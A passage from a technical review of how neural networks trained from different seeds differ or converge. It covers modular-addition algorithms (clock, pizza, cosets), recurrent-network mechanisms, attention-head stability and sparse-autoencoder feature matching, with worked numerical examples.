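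The BERT experiments give better evidence of a lasting split between runs. Juneja and colleagues compared the duplicate-question runs at three stages of fine-tuning. Runs in the weaker group near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but runs near the centre of either group moved further in. More training would probably not have brought those central runs together, and their early position helped predict their final behaviour. However, the researchers observed groups that had already formed and did not locate the step at which a small change could send a run to one group or the other.

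To find that step, researchers could perturb copies of one question network at many stages of training, as in the test for branching points in single runs, and sort the finished copies by the rule they follow. Early sensitivity to perturbation is not enough to identify the step, because perturbed runs can reach different weights and still follow the same rule.

### Larger models and richer data

Increasing a network's size can either increase or reduce the number of different outcomes across runs. Zhao and colleagues compared three-layer and six-layer networks on the question task, using 80 seeds per condition and varied data in which 90% of the sentences were centre-embedded. The three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%, and few applied either rule consistently. The six-layer networks were more consistent within each run but differed more across runs, with most reaching 100%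 and some ending at 0%.

On the counting task, the group of failed runs disappeared at the largest widths and depths. For Qwen2.5, the split on MMLU disappeared at 1.5 billion weights in the main comparison, but an appendix reports two-peaked accuracy at that size too, with 20 seeds per data mixture. In Jordan's paraphrase experiment, the larger BERT varied far more between fine-tuning runs than the smaller one.

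Longer pretraining may help. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but had more pretraining, with a slightly different objective. Juneja and colleagues found that its fine-tuned copies did better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear groups, although the barriers between them were about as high as for BERT. In their experiments, training BERT's new classifier before the rest of the network also greatly reduced the convexity gaps and the grouping. The runs then began full fine-tuning with similar classifiers, which achieved some of what more pretraining might have done.

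Richer data do not always help either, because mixed data can support both rules. On the question task, replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule noticeably less likely. Zhao and colleagues still found both rules when all the varied sentences favoured the hierarchical one, possibly because those sentences were not diverse enough.

Examples that contradict one rule are more effective. When Ahuja and colleagues added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the part of the network that followed the linear rule disappeared. Similarly, in the two-input model of redundant features, adding one example with inputs (1, 0) and target 1 leaves only one rule with zero loss.

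## Small networks whose learned algorithms have been worked out

To find out whether two runs reach their answers in the same way, researchers have to work out how each network computes them, which is easiest for small networks on simple tasks. The most studied task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. With 113 numbers instead of 12, there are 12,769 pairs to add, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Two networks that add every pair correctly give the same answer on every possible input, but they may still differ in their weights or in their computations, the first and fifth senses of sameness.

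### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the pairs. The networks memorised these pairs within about 1,400 epochs but needed around 10,000 to answer the others correctly. By then they used a method now known as the clock algorithm:

1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency.
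2. Multiply the coordinates of the two points to get the point at the angle w(a + b), since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies.

On a 12-hour clock, frequency 1 places neighbouring numbers 30° apart. The angles of 8 and 6 are 240° and 180°, which add up to 420°, or 60° after a full turn. That is the angle of 2. Frequency 5 places neighbouring numbers 150° apart, and the sum again lands on the angle of 2. The possible answers get these scores:

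| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours, so a small error could change the result. With both frequencies, it scores at least 1 higher than every other answer.

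In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, waves at five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance or worse, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Four more seeds led to the same algorithm with different frequencies:

| Run | Main frequencies, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
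| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency appears in more than two runs, as expected if all frequencies suit the data equally well. Multiplying every number by 3, modulo 113, turns each correct sum into another correct sum and turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 3. Two networks with one frequency each would therefore differ only in how they label the numbers. Weight matching could not align them, because it does not relabel the inputs or outputs. The runs also differ in how many waves they combine, and relabelling cannot turn five frequencies into three.

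### How a neuron gets its frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how the starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, which has 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all 11, but by the end of training each neuron has only one.

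The proof covers neurons that square their input. Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is the phase, or shift, of its input wave. Squaring this sum produces the useful term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), so the neuron's output wave needs a phase of 2φ to give the right answer. The frequency that starts strongest and closest to this phase relation wins. The neuron's output depends on the product of three weights (one output weight and two copies of an input weight), so the leading frequency grows by a larger percentage than its rivals, as in the two-input example with k = 3.

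Frequencies compete within each neuron until one dominates. Across the 512 neurons, each of the 11 frequencies dominates at least one. Neurons with the same frequency also have phases spread evenly around the circle, which cancels many of their individual errors. A different initialisation changes which neuron learns which frequency, but the population as a whole looks much the same.

The seed matters more when the network uses only a few frequencies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input neuron for each number learned every frequency. Networks with a second hidden layer, or with an embedding (a trainable list of numbers for each input), learned only a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

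### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention makes possible. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and replaced the attention pattern in some of them with a constant one. The networks with constant attention still added correctly, but apparently by taking the midpoint between the two points rather than adding their angles.

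The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle that depends only on the sum a + b. The lines for different answers cut the disc into slices, which gives the pizza algorithm its name. Finding the right slice takes only absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can compute. The score for each answer c is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock algorithm's score. The first measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. At frequency 1 on a 12-hour clock, this first factor is 0.87 for 8 + 6 but zero for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle. The network therefore needs circles at other frequencies to handle pairs for which the factor is small. In one network with constant attention, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

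Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first shows how much the network's confidence in the right answer depends on the difference a − b, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). It was 0.17 for an example network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. The second is the cosine similarity between the output's responses to small changes in each number's embedding. It was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

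They then trained many networks whose attention ranged from constant to ordinary. Networks with less flexible attention learned the pizza, and those with more flexible attention learned the clock. In wider networks, the switch to the clock required more flexible attention. Some networks seemed to use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others. The architecture therefore had a large effect on which algorithm a network learned. These experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of the seed, because the settings changed from run to run along with the starting weights.

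The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a more general method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify it. For example, 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases. The numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave that remainder when divided by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 leave it when divided by 4. Only 2 is in both sets, so it is the answer. Mathematicians call these sets cosets, and a wave of frequency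 4 can peak at exactly the numbers in the first set.

A prime such as 59 has no divisors other than 1 and itself, but a wave can still pick out an approximate coset, which is a set of numbers that sit close together on the circle at the wave's frequency. Each neuron narrows the answer down to one such set, and the correct answer is the number that best fits all the sets.

The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to score clearly above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By its formula, nine random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that, for a modulus of 113, the right answer outscores every other by a quarter of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times larger, twelve are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically. McCracken and colleagues tested transformers and simpler networks with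 one to four layers, over a range of training settings. In nearly all of them, the input to each first-layer neuron was close to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, and replacing the neurons with such waves usually left accuracy unchanged.

The fit of the general description adds little to what was already known, because any wave is positive on an approximate coset, so the description fits any network whose neurons are waves. The logarithmic growth is more informative because it might not have appeared. A test with 66 numbers is also more informative. Networks in that test learned frequencies that are divisors of 66 more often than they learned other frequencies, which one would expect from the remainder theorem but not from the clock and pizza descriptions alone.

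Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that networks with constant and ordinary attention carry out the same computation. They compared these two architectures with two simpler ones, one that adds the embeddings of a and b and one that places them side by side. The main text gives 703 as the total number of networks, but an appendix gives 703 as the number for each architecture.

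For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. With either kind of attention, this was usually a pair with a close to b. That is what the midpoint method predicts, because

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

and the first cosine is largest when x = y. On a measure of the distance between two distributions, the attention architectures were only 0.02 apart, compared with about 0.1 between either of them and the networks that add embeddings. The inputs to the neurons at each frequency formed a disc in all three architectures. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock.

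Placing the embeddings side by side produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the two as the same family of shapes, since the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This is a loose notion of sameness, because a projection can discard information. On a 12-hour clock at frequency 1, the pairs (10, 4) and (9, 3) both fall at the centre of the disc, although their sums are 2 and 0. They are separate points on the torus, so the next layer can distinguish them.

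The case for a shared geometry is good for the first hidden layer, and it undermines the original description of the clock. But the outputs of Zhong and colleagues' two example networks still differ, since one network's confidence depended on a − b much more than the other's, so two networks can start with the same kind of disc and process it differently.

An accurate network whose neurons do not respond in waves would count against the unifying claims. So would a number of frequencies that grows in proportion to the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no embedding already show such growth, but McCracken and colleagues' logarithmic claim does not cover them. The geometric claim would fail if the inputs to the first hidden layer often formed a ring, as the clock algorithm requires. Both unifying theories begin by assuming waves, so the non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues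 set aside would be a good place to look for counterexamples.

### Combining shuffles

A similar dispute concerns groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of shuffling a few cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the clock algorithm to the task of combining such operations. In their account, the network represents each operation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, as the clock algorithm combines rotations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) then studied networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.

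The two descriptions can overlap, as they do for shuffles of three cards. Each of the six shuffles can be written as a 3 × 3 table, with a 1 in row i and column j if card j moves to position i, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the tables for two shuffles gives the table for one followed by the other. The entry in row i and column j also marks a coset, because it is 1 for the two shuffles that send card j to position i and 0 for the other four. A neuron that computes this entry therefore fits both descriptions.

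Networks trained on addition and on permutations both narrow down the answer with overlapping sets (approximate cosets), but their weights carry out different formulas, because the addition networks use waves and the permutation networks use exact sets. Whether they share an algorithm therefore depends on whether "algorithm" means the strategy or the formula. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use the shared strategy, but they tested only modular addition. If a network learned another group accurately without using approximate cosets, that would refute the conjecture.

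### A handful of mechanisms in recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence by feeding its activity back into itself at every step, so its solution is a pattern of activity over time. Neuroscientists train such networks on laboratory tasks to develop hypotheses about how brains might solve the same tasks, often assuming that one trained network is typical.

*Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) tested that assumption, beginning with a network of two neurons and four weights. The network's activity had to move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten units of time. Across 10,000 random starts, the activity settled near the target in some networks, repeatedly looped past it in others, and in the rest passed through it once and faded to zero. Some solutions lay on one continuous surface in weight space and others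 in separate regions. The paper traced each network's type of solution back to its starting weights.

They then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of three larger tasks. In one, the network received two pulses and had to produce a third after an equal interval. Some networks used separate patterns of activity for the two intervals. Others began counting down from the longest training interval at the first pulse, then jumped back to an earlier point in the countdown at the second. If the second pulse came too late, a countdown network responded before that pulse arrived. The types therefore differed in the fourth sense as well as the fifth, although all the networks did well on ordinary trials.

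Turner and colleagues sorted the networks by reducing each one's activity to a small diagram of states and the transitions between them. Four diagrams covered 93% of the networks on the interval task. A classifier could predict a network's type better than chance from its activity on ordinary trials alone. It often confused two of the types, which behaved alike until after the response.

The mix of solution types varied with the architecture. The most common type among GRUs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control their memory, did not occur in any of the 400 simpler networks, though some other types appeared in every architecture tested.

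Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) had earlier found mostly universal mechanisms across thousands of recurrent networks. The choice of task may explain why their results disagree with those of Turner and colleagues, whose networks differed only in degree on one of the earlier tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that a task allows fewer solutions if it requires an informative output throughout, since checking only the final answer doesn't constrain what the network does before then.

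### Controlling how much solutions vary

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested how such constraints affect variety. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 random starts per condition, and stopped training at a fixed error so that the networks performed about equally well. They then made three comparisons:

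- **Activity:** how similarly the networks' activity evolves over time, ignoring rotations
- **Weights:** how far apart the recurrent weights are after the best reordering of the neurons
- **Behaviour:** how much the networks' errors vary when a trial or a delay is twice as long as in training

They made the tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening a delay, or asking for an extra answer. They also varied the strength of feature learning, which is how much training changes a network's initial features instead of reusing them.

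| Change | Activity | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Further apart | Less varied |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Further apart | More varied |
| Wider network | More alike | Closer together | Less varied |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | More alike | Closer together | Less varied |

Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike. Huang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the initial features are not enough for a hard task, so the weights have to move further from their starting values and end up more spread out. Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to whether two recurrent networks work the same way.

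The networks became more similar as they got wider when the researchers scaled the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning constant. Without this scaling, widening a standard network usually weakens feature learning, which can make the activity of different runs less alike.

An average distance also cannot show whether the networks fall into types. The average over all pairs is about 0.5 if half the networks use one mechanism and half use another, with a distance of 1 between the mechanisms and 0 within each, but it is also 0.5 if every pair of networks differs by 0.5. The results show that harder tasks reduce the overall spread, but not whether they do so by removing some mechanisms or by making all of them more alike.

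Some features can vary between runs while others stay the same. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every run, the slowest rhythm had its own population of neurons, while the three faster rhythms shared neurons in ways that differed between runs. The networks could switch rhythm by activating different neurons, shifting the average level of activity or changing the timing between neurons, and the method for a given switch also depended on the run.

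### Why the menu is short

Across these tasks, the seed can affect which neurons do a given job, which frequencies a network uses and how its activity changes over time, yet most of the networks that researchers have decoded use one of a few methods. Other methods may exist but be hard to reach from a random start. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tested this by penalising each new network if its activity resembled that of earlier ones. The resulting networks solved the tasks without the steady states that ordinary training produces, and some did better on difficult unfamiliar trials.

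*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) explains why keeping the weights small favours one steady pattern of activity in a linear network that has to reproduce a number after a delay τ. If a single neuron has feedback weight w, its activity changes by a factor of e^((w − 1)τ) during the delay. The neuron holds the number steady when w = 1, but when w = 0 and τ = 5 its activity decays to less than 1%, so the input weight would have to be about 148 to compensate. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution similar to the steady one.

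Keeping total activity low favours a very different solution, in which a chain passes the signal through many patterns and amplifies it only around the time of the answer. In the paper's construction, doubling the chain's length roughly halves the activity. Networks trained in the usual way from different small initial weights would nearly all use the steady pattern, so their similarity would reflect the training method as much as the task.

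These comparisons between seeds all used separate random starts, so they do not show whether a tiny difference can change the mechanism. Modular addition would be a good task for testing this, because one could change a single starting weight slightly and compare the frequencies neuron by neuron. If the theory of He and colleagues holds, only neurons in which two frequencies are nearly tied should change, and the network as a whole should still use the same set of frequencies.

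## Features and circuits of language models across seeds

Researchers understand only fragments of how any language model computes its answers. They cannot yet compare two language models algorithm by algorithm, as they can with networks for modular addition, so they ask whether individual parts of one network have counterparts in another. This only partly tests the fifth sense of sameness, and even such partial tests are uncommon. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. They add that studying a phenomenon across seeds involves a theoretical choice to treat whatever differs between seeds as noise.

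Researchers compare attention heads, the residual stream and features across seeds. For each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones. These weights add up to 1 and together form the head's attention pattern. The residual stream is what every layer reads from and adds to. Features are directions in that stream that stand for properties of the text, such as being part of a date. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features.

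### Attention patterns across retrainings

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-like models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four had two, four or eight layers and eight or sixteen heads per layer. Half of these 24 left out the layers of neurons that normally follow attention, and half used AdamW instead of Adam. The researchers trained each of these configurations 50 times, from different random starting weights, on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations copied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, and had five runs each on 9 billion tokens.

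To score a head in one run, they compared it with the heads of another run in four steps:

1. Give both networks the same prompt, write each head's attention pattern as one long vector, and compute the cosine similarity between the head's vector and that of every head in the same layer of the other network.
2. Average each similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the head's best match.
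4. Repeat this for all the other runs and average the best-match scores.

A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same pattern in that layer. The order of the heads does not affect the score. Rotating the residual stream does not affect it either, because attention patterns refer to positions in the text.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, trained with Adam, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. All the eight-layer and twelve-layer models scored lowest near the middle, and the gap between the best and worst layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

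A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical score for unrelated heads. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token will agree at the first two positions, whatever the text. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second token's previous token is the first. With n tokens, the two heads therefore have a cosine similarity of 2/n, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. This automatic agreement may explain part of another result, a sharp fall in stability as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

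Variety within a layer also affects the score. Heads in the early and late layers had patterns much like those of other heads in the same layer, while heads in the middle layers were the most distinct. If all eight heads in a layer do nearly the same thing, each will have a good match in another run, and several can share the same match because the procedure does not pair heads one to one. The lower scores in the middle layers may therefore come partly from greater variety within each network. The score also measures only where a head gets its information, so two heads that score 1 could still write different things to the residual stream.

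AdamW, which includes weight decay, clearly raised stability in the eight-layer and twelve-layer models and in all the attention-only models, usually with almost no change in perplexity. In two-layer and four-layer models with ordinary neurons, the gain was small. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, but in the eight-layer models that correlation ranged from −0.84 to −0.03, and each figure was calculated from only eight layers. The experiment is good evidence that weight decay makes runs more alike, but weaker evidence that it does so by limiting the size of the query weights.

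The residual stream was more stable than the heads across architectures and optimisers. This is plausible because the stream adds up the outputs of many heads. If two heads contribute 3 and 1 in one run and 2 and 2 in another, the total is 4 in both. But Bali and colleagues scored the stream with a measure that ignores rotations and the heads with cosine similarity, so the scores are not on the same scale.

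They also switched off heads one at a time. Relative to other heads in the same layer, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions in later layers than in early ones. The correlations within layers were small and noisy, so this only hints that the parts that vary between runs include important ones.

### How many parts carry the answer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, asked how few of a network's components are enough to produce its answer. They began with 30 recurrent networks that take a string of zeros and ones and output whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, all with 100% accuracy.

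To test a set of units, the researchers recorded its activity on one input and copied it into the network's run on another. Suppose a network has processed 101, which contains an even number of ones. They replace the activity of the chosen units with their activity after 100, which contains an odd number. The network then receives one more 1. If it outputs "even", as it would have done after 100, the chosen units determined the output. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set for which the swap's success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

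At a 90% threshold, ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had three and one had four. The networks gave the same answers but concentrated the information to different degrees.

The researchers ran a similar test on GPT-2 small and on five models with the same architecture that shared a training recipe and differed from one another only in seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. At the main threshold, each of the five seed models needed two attention heads, and only one pair among its 144 heads was enough. GPT-2 small needed three, but it was not trained with the shared recipe, so the extra head cannot be attributed to its seed. At a threshold of 95%, some seed models needed two heads and others three.

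The threshold matters because circuit size is a whole number. Suppose the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another. At a threshold of 95%, the first model has a circuit of two heads and the second needs at least three, although the two pairs perform almost equally well. At 90%, both models have a circuit of two heads.

Circuit size can also change within a run. In ten of the recurrent networks, it changed while accuracy stayed the same. In one language model, at the 95% threshold, it went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training. A difference of one head between two seeds is therefore no larger than the difference between two checkpoints of a single run. Circuit size is also not enough to tell whether two networks use the same method, because one could use two units and the other three for the same computation, or both could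 use two units for different computations.

He and colleagues also show why such tests have to include measurements from inside the network. They built a recurrent network and a chain without feedback that respond identically to every input at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

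### Four small models through training

Individual attention heads can differ across seeds while the network as a whole keeps the same organisation. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for that organisation in four runs of a two-layer, attention-only transformer with 3 million weights. The runs differed in both starting weights and data order.

They described each token by its susceptibilities, one for each of the 16 heads. The susceptibility of head C for token y after text x is

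χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

The researchers make small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low. The term φ_C is the rise in the overall loss L when only head C changes, and ℓ_xy is the loss on a single token. If changes to the head that raise L also make that token especially hard to predict, χ is negative and the head supports the prediction. If χ is positive, the head hinders it.

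Wang and colleagues then mapped 260,000 tokens with UMAP, a method that places points with similar lists of numbers close together. In all four runs the map was a long, thin body, with tokens that the heads broadly supported at one end and tokens that they broadly opposed at the other. Tokens that continue a phrase from earlier in the text formed a band along one side, and spaces that follow other spaces formed a fin.

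The heads behind this shared layout differed. An earlier study of the same models had identified the heads that attend to the previous token and the induction heads, which use that information to continue repeated phrases:

| Run | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seed 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Seed 4 | 2 | 2 |

The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it doesn't matter if models trained from different seeds use different heads in the same layer for the same function. If the number of heads that share the function differs, that is a real difference because reordering the heads cannot remove it, although it may also depend on how strictly one defines an induction head.

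The runs also reached the shared layout by different routes. In the first run, many of the space tokens had broken away from the main body by step 9,000, and they rejoined it later as the fin. The second run had a similar break, but the third and fourth did not.

The evidence for a common layout is visual and comes from only four runs of one small architecture. UMAP can distort distances, although Wang and colleagues dismissed any pattern that did not appear across a wide range of settings. In the first run, the contrast between broadly supported and broadly opposed tokens accounted for 95% of the variance. All four runs used the same training text, so this contrast may reflect the text more than how functions are divided within the networks. The bands are better evidence of learned organisation because they were mostly absent at step 900 and appeared during training, so neither the text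 alone nor the measure alone produced them.

### Features and the dictionary's seed

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity h at one point in a model by

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first computes how active each feature is, and σ sets all but a few of these numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the features. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder is also a trained network with random starting weights, so a comparison of features involves two seeds, one for the language model and one for the autoencoder.

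Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, changed only the dictionary's seed. They used one fixed model, Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns texts into vectors. They trained two dictionaries at each of three sizes and paired features one to one, counting a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7:

| Features in the dictionary | Features with a match | Share |
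|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of features that match falls as dictionaries get larger, but the number rises 38-fold. Peng and colleagues' theory accounts for both trends by proposing that a small dictionary has room only for the most common features, while a larger one keeps most of these and adds rarer ones that the data determine less firmly. Consistent with this, 72.6% of the features in their 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 entries, and common features were more likely to persist. However, the table is a small test with only one retraining at each size, and the largest dictionary used 64 active features per text, while the others used 32.

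In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For each feature, they measured how often a similar one appeared in the other 95 dictionaries. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of them, but few features were near that average. Many recurred in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none.

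The unstable features, those that did not recur, were mostly minor. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in activity, the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one, but this still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than switching off the stable features.

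Many unstable features also seem to describe the same part of the activity in different ways. Suppose one dictionary has features along the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

These three directions are also at right angles and span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between features of the two dictionaries is 0.67, so no feature recurs at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also described the unstable features of other dictionaries well. However, this shared subspace has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical feature's squared length, so only agreement above this level counts as evidence.

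The number of features that match across seeds can depend as much on the definition of a match as on the seed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for each pair of dictionaries: the average similarity of each feature's best match, the share of features whose best match is above 0.7, and, most strictly, the share for which the encoder and decoder give the same best match, each with a similarity above 0.7. If four features have best decoder matches of 0.95, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.40, the average is 0.72 and the share above 0.7 is 75%. If the encoder gives a different best match for one of the first three, the strictest figure is 50%.

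### Features and the model's seed

Dictionaries trained separately on two language models will differ partly because of the dictionaries' own seeds. One way to avoid this is to train a dictionary on one model and apply it unchanged to another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this with nine of the PolyPythias runs of Pythia-70M, which differ in both starting weights and training batches.

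The dictionary failed on the other runs. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activity. At most points in the network it was negative, so guessing the average would have been better. McCann then looked for the rotation R that brings the second run's activity A₂ as close as possible to the first run's activity A₁, by minimising

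‖A₂R − A₁‖

After this rotation the same dictionary worked well. The ranges cover seven points in the residual stream:

| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activity in the two runs | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

Transformers are symmetric under rotation of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect runs from different seeds to share an orientation. McCann found that the rotations fitted to align runs were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Comparing feature directions without first aligning the runs could therefore make two runs with the same features appear unrelated.

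The evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the runs compute the same function in rotated coordinates, because good reconstruction is a weak test of shared features. McCann also trained small transformers to track nested brackets. In these models, the dictionary reconstructed another run's rotated activity with an explained variance of about 0.98 to 0.99, but random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activity scored 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that only aligns the overall shape of the two runs' activity could therefore produce most of the recovery.

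The correlations of individual features, a more direct test of the claim, show only partial agreement. In the bracket models, McCann also removed ten components one at a time and compared the effects across runs, after aligning the weights as well as possible. The effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the runs' outputs were nearly identical. Like the attention-head results, this suggests that runs distribute the same computation differently among their components.

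McCann also trained a separate dictionary on each Pythia run and found that the features' best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation, which is puzzling. If the runs differ by a random rotation, a shared feature should point in unrelated directions in the two runs, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.16. McCann attributes the high similarity to the decoders agreeing while the encoders do not, but a random rotation should affect both. The dictionaries may have started from the same random weights and kept much of them, in which case the high similarity would be weak evidence of similarity between the language models. Training the dictionaries from different seeds would test this.

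Comparing when features are active, rather than their directions, avoids the need for a rotation. Peng and colleagues compared two embedding models this way, one from Google and one from Nvidia, with 131,072 features each. About 11,000 features (8%) had a match in the other model, meaning a feature whose activity on the same texts correlated with theirs at 0.7 or above. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to about 27,000 (21%). The shared features included mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in computer code. The models differ in far more than their seeds, so the overlap suggests that some features come from subject matter common to their training data. The comparison does not estimate how many features two seeds of one model would share.

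### How a measure can create or hide similarity

Suppose two networks each place six words on a line:

| | cat | lion | oak | pine | car | van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so by that measure they agree completely. If we compare the two nearest neighbours of each word instead, only half of them are the same. A third option is centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Bali and colleagues used for the residual stream. In its simplest form it is

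CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where K_A is a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs in network A, after subtracting the average activity. CKA is 1 for identical tables and also for rotated copies. Here it is about 0.25. The networks group the words in the same way but arrange the groups differently, and the three measures give that difference different weights.

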